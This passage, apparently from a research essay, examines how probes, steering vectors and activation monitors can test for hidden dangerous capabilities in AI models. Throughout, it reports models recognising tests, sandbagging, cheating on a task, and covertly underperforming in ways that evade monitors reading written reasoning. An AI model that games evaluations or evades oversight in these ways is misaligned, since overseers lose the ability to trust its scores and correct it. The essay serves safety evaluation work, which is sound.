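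Developers have begun to report such checks in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has sections on probing and suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a secondary account, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8% when researchers subtracted that representation from its activations.

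In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic applied the method to capability as well as behaviour. It recorded the model's activations on paired prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation, and took the difference as a steering vector. It then subtracted a small multiple of this vector from the model's activations while the model worked. As a control, it did the same with vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it.

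One of the four test-awareness vectors made the model moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator. Neither the test-awareness vectors nor vectors associated with refusal significantly changed the model's scores on two sets of biology questions, about laboratory protocols and DNA cloning. Anthropic describes this as no evidence of sandbagging.

The biology result is weaker than it sounds, for three reasons. First, the questions were separate from the evaluations that decide which safeguards a model gets. Second, steering only partly suppressed test awareness. In a blackmail scenario, a tool that describes activations in words still found signs of unspoken awareness fairly often after steering. Third, it isn't clear that the same steering would restore a hidden ability. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*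 (Hua et al., 2026) comes closest to showing that it could. Hua et al. trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) mainly when it was being tested. Steering with a vector taken from the model before that training made it behave as it would in deployment. But adding type hints is a habit, and a model that hides a skill may be harder to steer.

The same card describes a check that doesn't use the model's internals. A second model graded 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations, and researchers reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit sandbagging. They then looked for tasks on which later versions of the model did clearly worse than earlier ones, and found eight among about 200. Refusals, flawed tasks and a quirk in short contexts explained six of these. The other two, on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear subjects, remained unexplained,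 though Anthropic thinks the cause was harmless variation. It would have been more useful to try the steering vectors on those two tasks than on a general biology test.

### Recognising a test and underperforming on it

Later cards report that test awareness is common inside models. According to the unofficial summary *Evaluation Awareness*, the white-box part of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview found that in about 29% of transcripts, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The June card for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. Anthropic still considers the trend worth watching.

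By November, the measure had become more demanding. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected test awareness to a concrete choice. Its transcripts scored 6 or more 43% of the time, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

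The strongest objection to using test awareness as evidence of a hidden capability is that awareness doesn't show which way a model's behaviour will change, since a model can recognise a test and still do its best. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task, but in 7% when the prompt included a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction when they compared six models on a test of respecting warnings and in similar real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts when they guessed the test's purpose correctly and in 23% when they took it for the opposite kind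 of test.

A high reading for test awareness is therefore a reason to change the test and measure again. An evaluator could make the task more realistic, or use steering to suppress the awareness and see whether the score changes. Steering may become less reliable for this, because *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that models can detect it. However, the study treats detecting steering and resisting it as separate abilities.

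### Why transcripts may no longer be enough

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives good reason to doubt that evaluators can still catch deliberate underperformance by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI told two models to underperform on WMDP questions, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% for both. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading only the written reasoning caught nearly 100% of the deliberate errors by the older GPT-5.6 Sol but less than 11% of those by GPT-6 Astra. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which reads whole transcripts, caught almost none from either model on these questions, even when the models weren't told to avoid detection.

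OpenAI told the models to underperform, so the result shows what Astra can do but gives little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Transcripts also reveal less when a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes without any written reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although contamination may have inflated the estimate.

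OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for auditing techniques that go beyond written reasoning, and the system card names activation monitoring as one candidate. This is a reason to develop internal methods, but it would be premature to assume that they already work. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that the ability to monitor written reasoning "has no good substitute now". The problem has probably grown since then. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than its predecessor and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

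OpenAI already uses probes to identify refusals in its biology tests, then counts every refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper estimate. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the expert baseline of 80%. The adjustment probably overstates Astra's knowledge, since the model would not have answered every refused question correctly. It also catches only refusals, so a model that gave wrong answers on purpose would keep its low score.

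### Evidence about whether training taught the skill

When fine-tuning succeeds, a probe trained beforehand can help show what information the model already contained. In the worked example, a high score alone gives a 67% chance that the capability was present before fine-tuning, and the probe's result either raises this to 86% or lowers it to 50%. In the closest real case, the Evo 2 genome model, fine-tuning barely changed what a probe could decode, as one would expect if some of the information was there from the start.

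Other internal tools can trace where an answer came from. During the training of Opus 4.6, the answer key for one geometry problem listed 48 instead of the correct 24. The model repeatedly worked out 24 and then wrote 48. Anthropic traced the 48 to an internal feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem, which supports the view that it had memorised the answer. An evaluator could look for the same pattern after fine-tuning on hazardous questions, to see whether the model recognises the questions or works out the answers. This example is a single transcript, though, and a wrong answer is easier to trace than a right one, because a right answer could come from either memory or reasoning.

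The strongest objection is that a probe for facts can't show where a skill came from. A model might know every fact before fine-tuning and learn how to combine them from the training examples. A developer that wanted to dismiss a high score could also cite a negative probe result, even though in the example that result would still leave a 50% chance that the model had the capability before fine-tuning.

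### Deciding where to spend elicitation effort

Internal evidence may be most useful for deciding where to do further fine-tuning. In the worked example, 865 models have low scores after the first training run. Repeating the work on only the 177 that the probe flags takes a fifth of the effort of repeating it on all of them, and covers 6 of the 10 missed capabilities. An evaluator with one model and many hazardous tasks could divide the effort between tasks in the same way.

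Some research supports this use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which one copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. During the audit of Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed test awareness that the model had not stated, and the researchers confirmed such findings with independent methods. Automated agents that used the descriptions were also better than agents without them at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without access to its training data. The descriptions could help with the limited-parameter test for hidden behaviours, which works only if an auditor already suspects the right behaviour. Internal evidence can also guide the training itself, and researchers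 have used it to choose which attention heads to train in locked models.

The strongest objection is that a false lead takes time the evaluator could have spent searching more widely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train their descriptions to allow accurate reconstruction, but the training doesn't directly reward faithfulness. The hazard-word readout in *DANGERLENS* was at best a weak guide to how a model would respond to further training. An evaluator should therefore keep some of the budget for tasks that the internal evidence doesn't flag, because 4 of the 10 missed capabilities in the example are there.

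### Where training is impossible

An outside evaluator may have access to a model's activations but not permission to train it. With the same invented rates and a prior of 10%, a negative probe alone lowers the chance that the capability is present to 5.3%, and a positive one raises it to 25%. A negative probe is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent than fine-tuning that fails to elicit it, which lowers the chance to 1.2%.

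Fine-tuning is also too slow to help with a conversation that is happening now, but activation classifiers can read the model's internal state while it serves users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company added them to its safeguards for GPT-5.6 to detect cyberabuse.

The strongest objection is that such a classifier, like any probe for harmful requests, doesn't measure capability. Developers can use it to limit misuse of a capability they already know about, but if it flags nothing, that isn't evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability.
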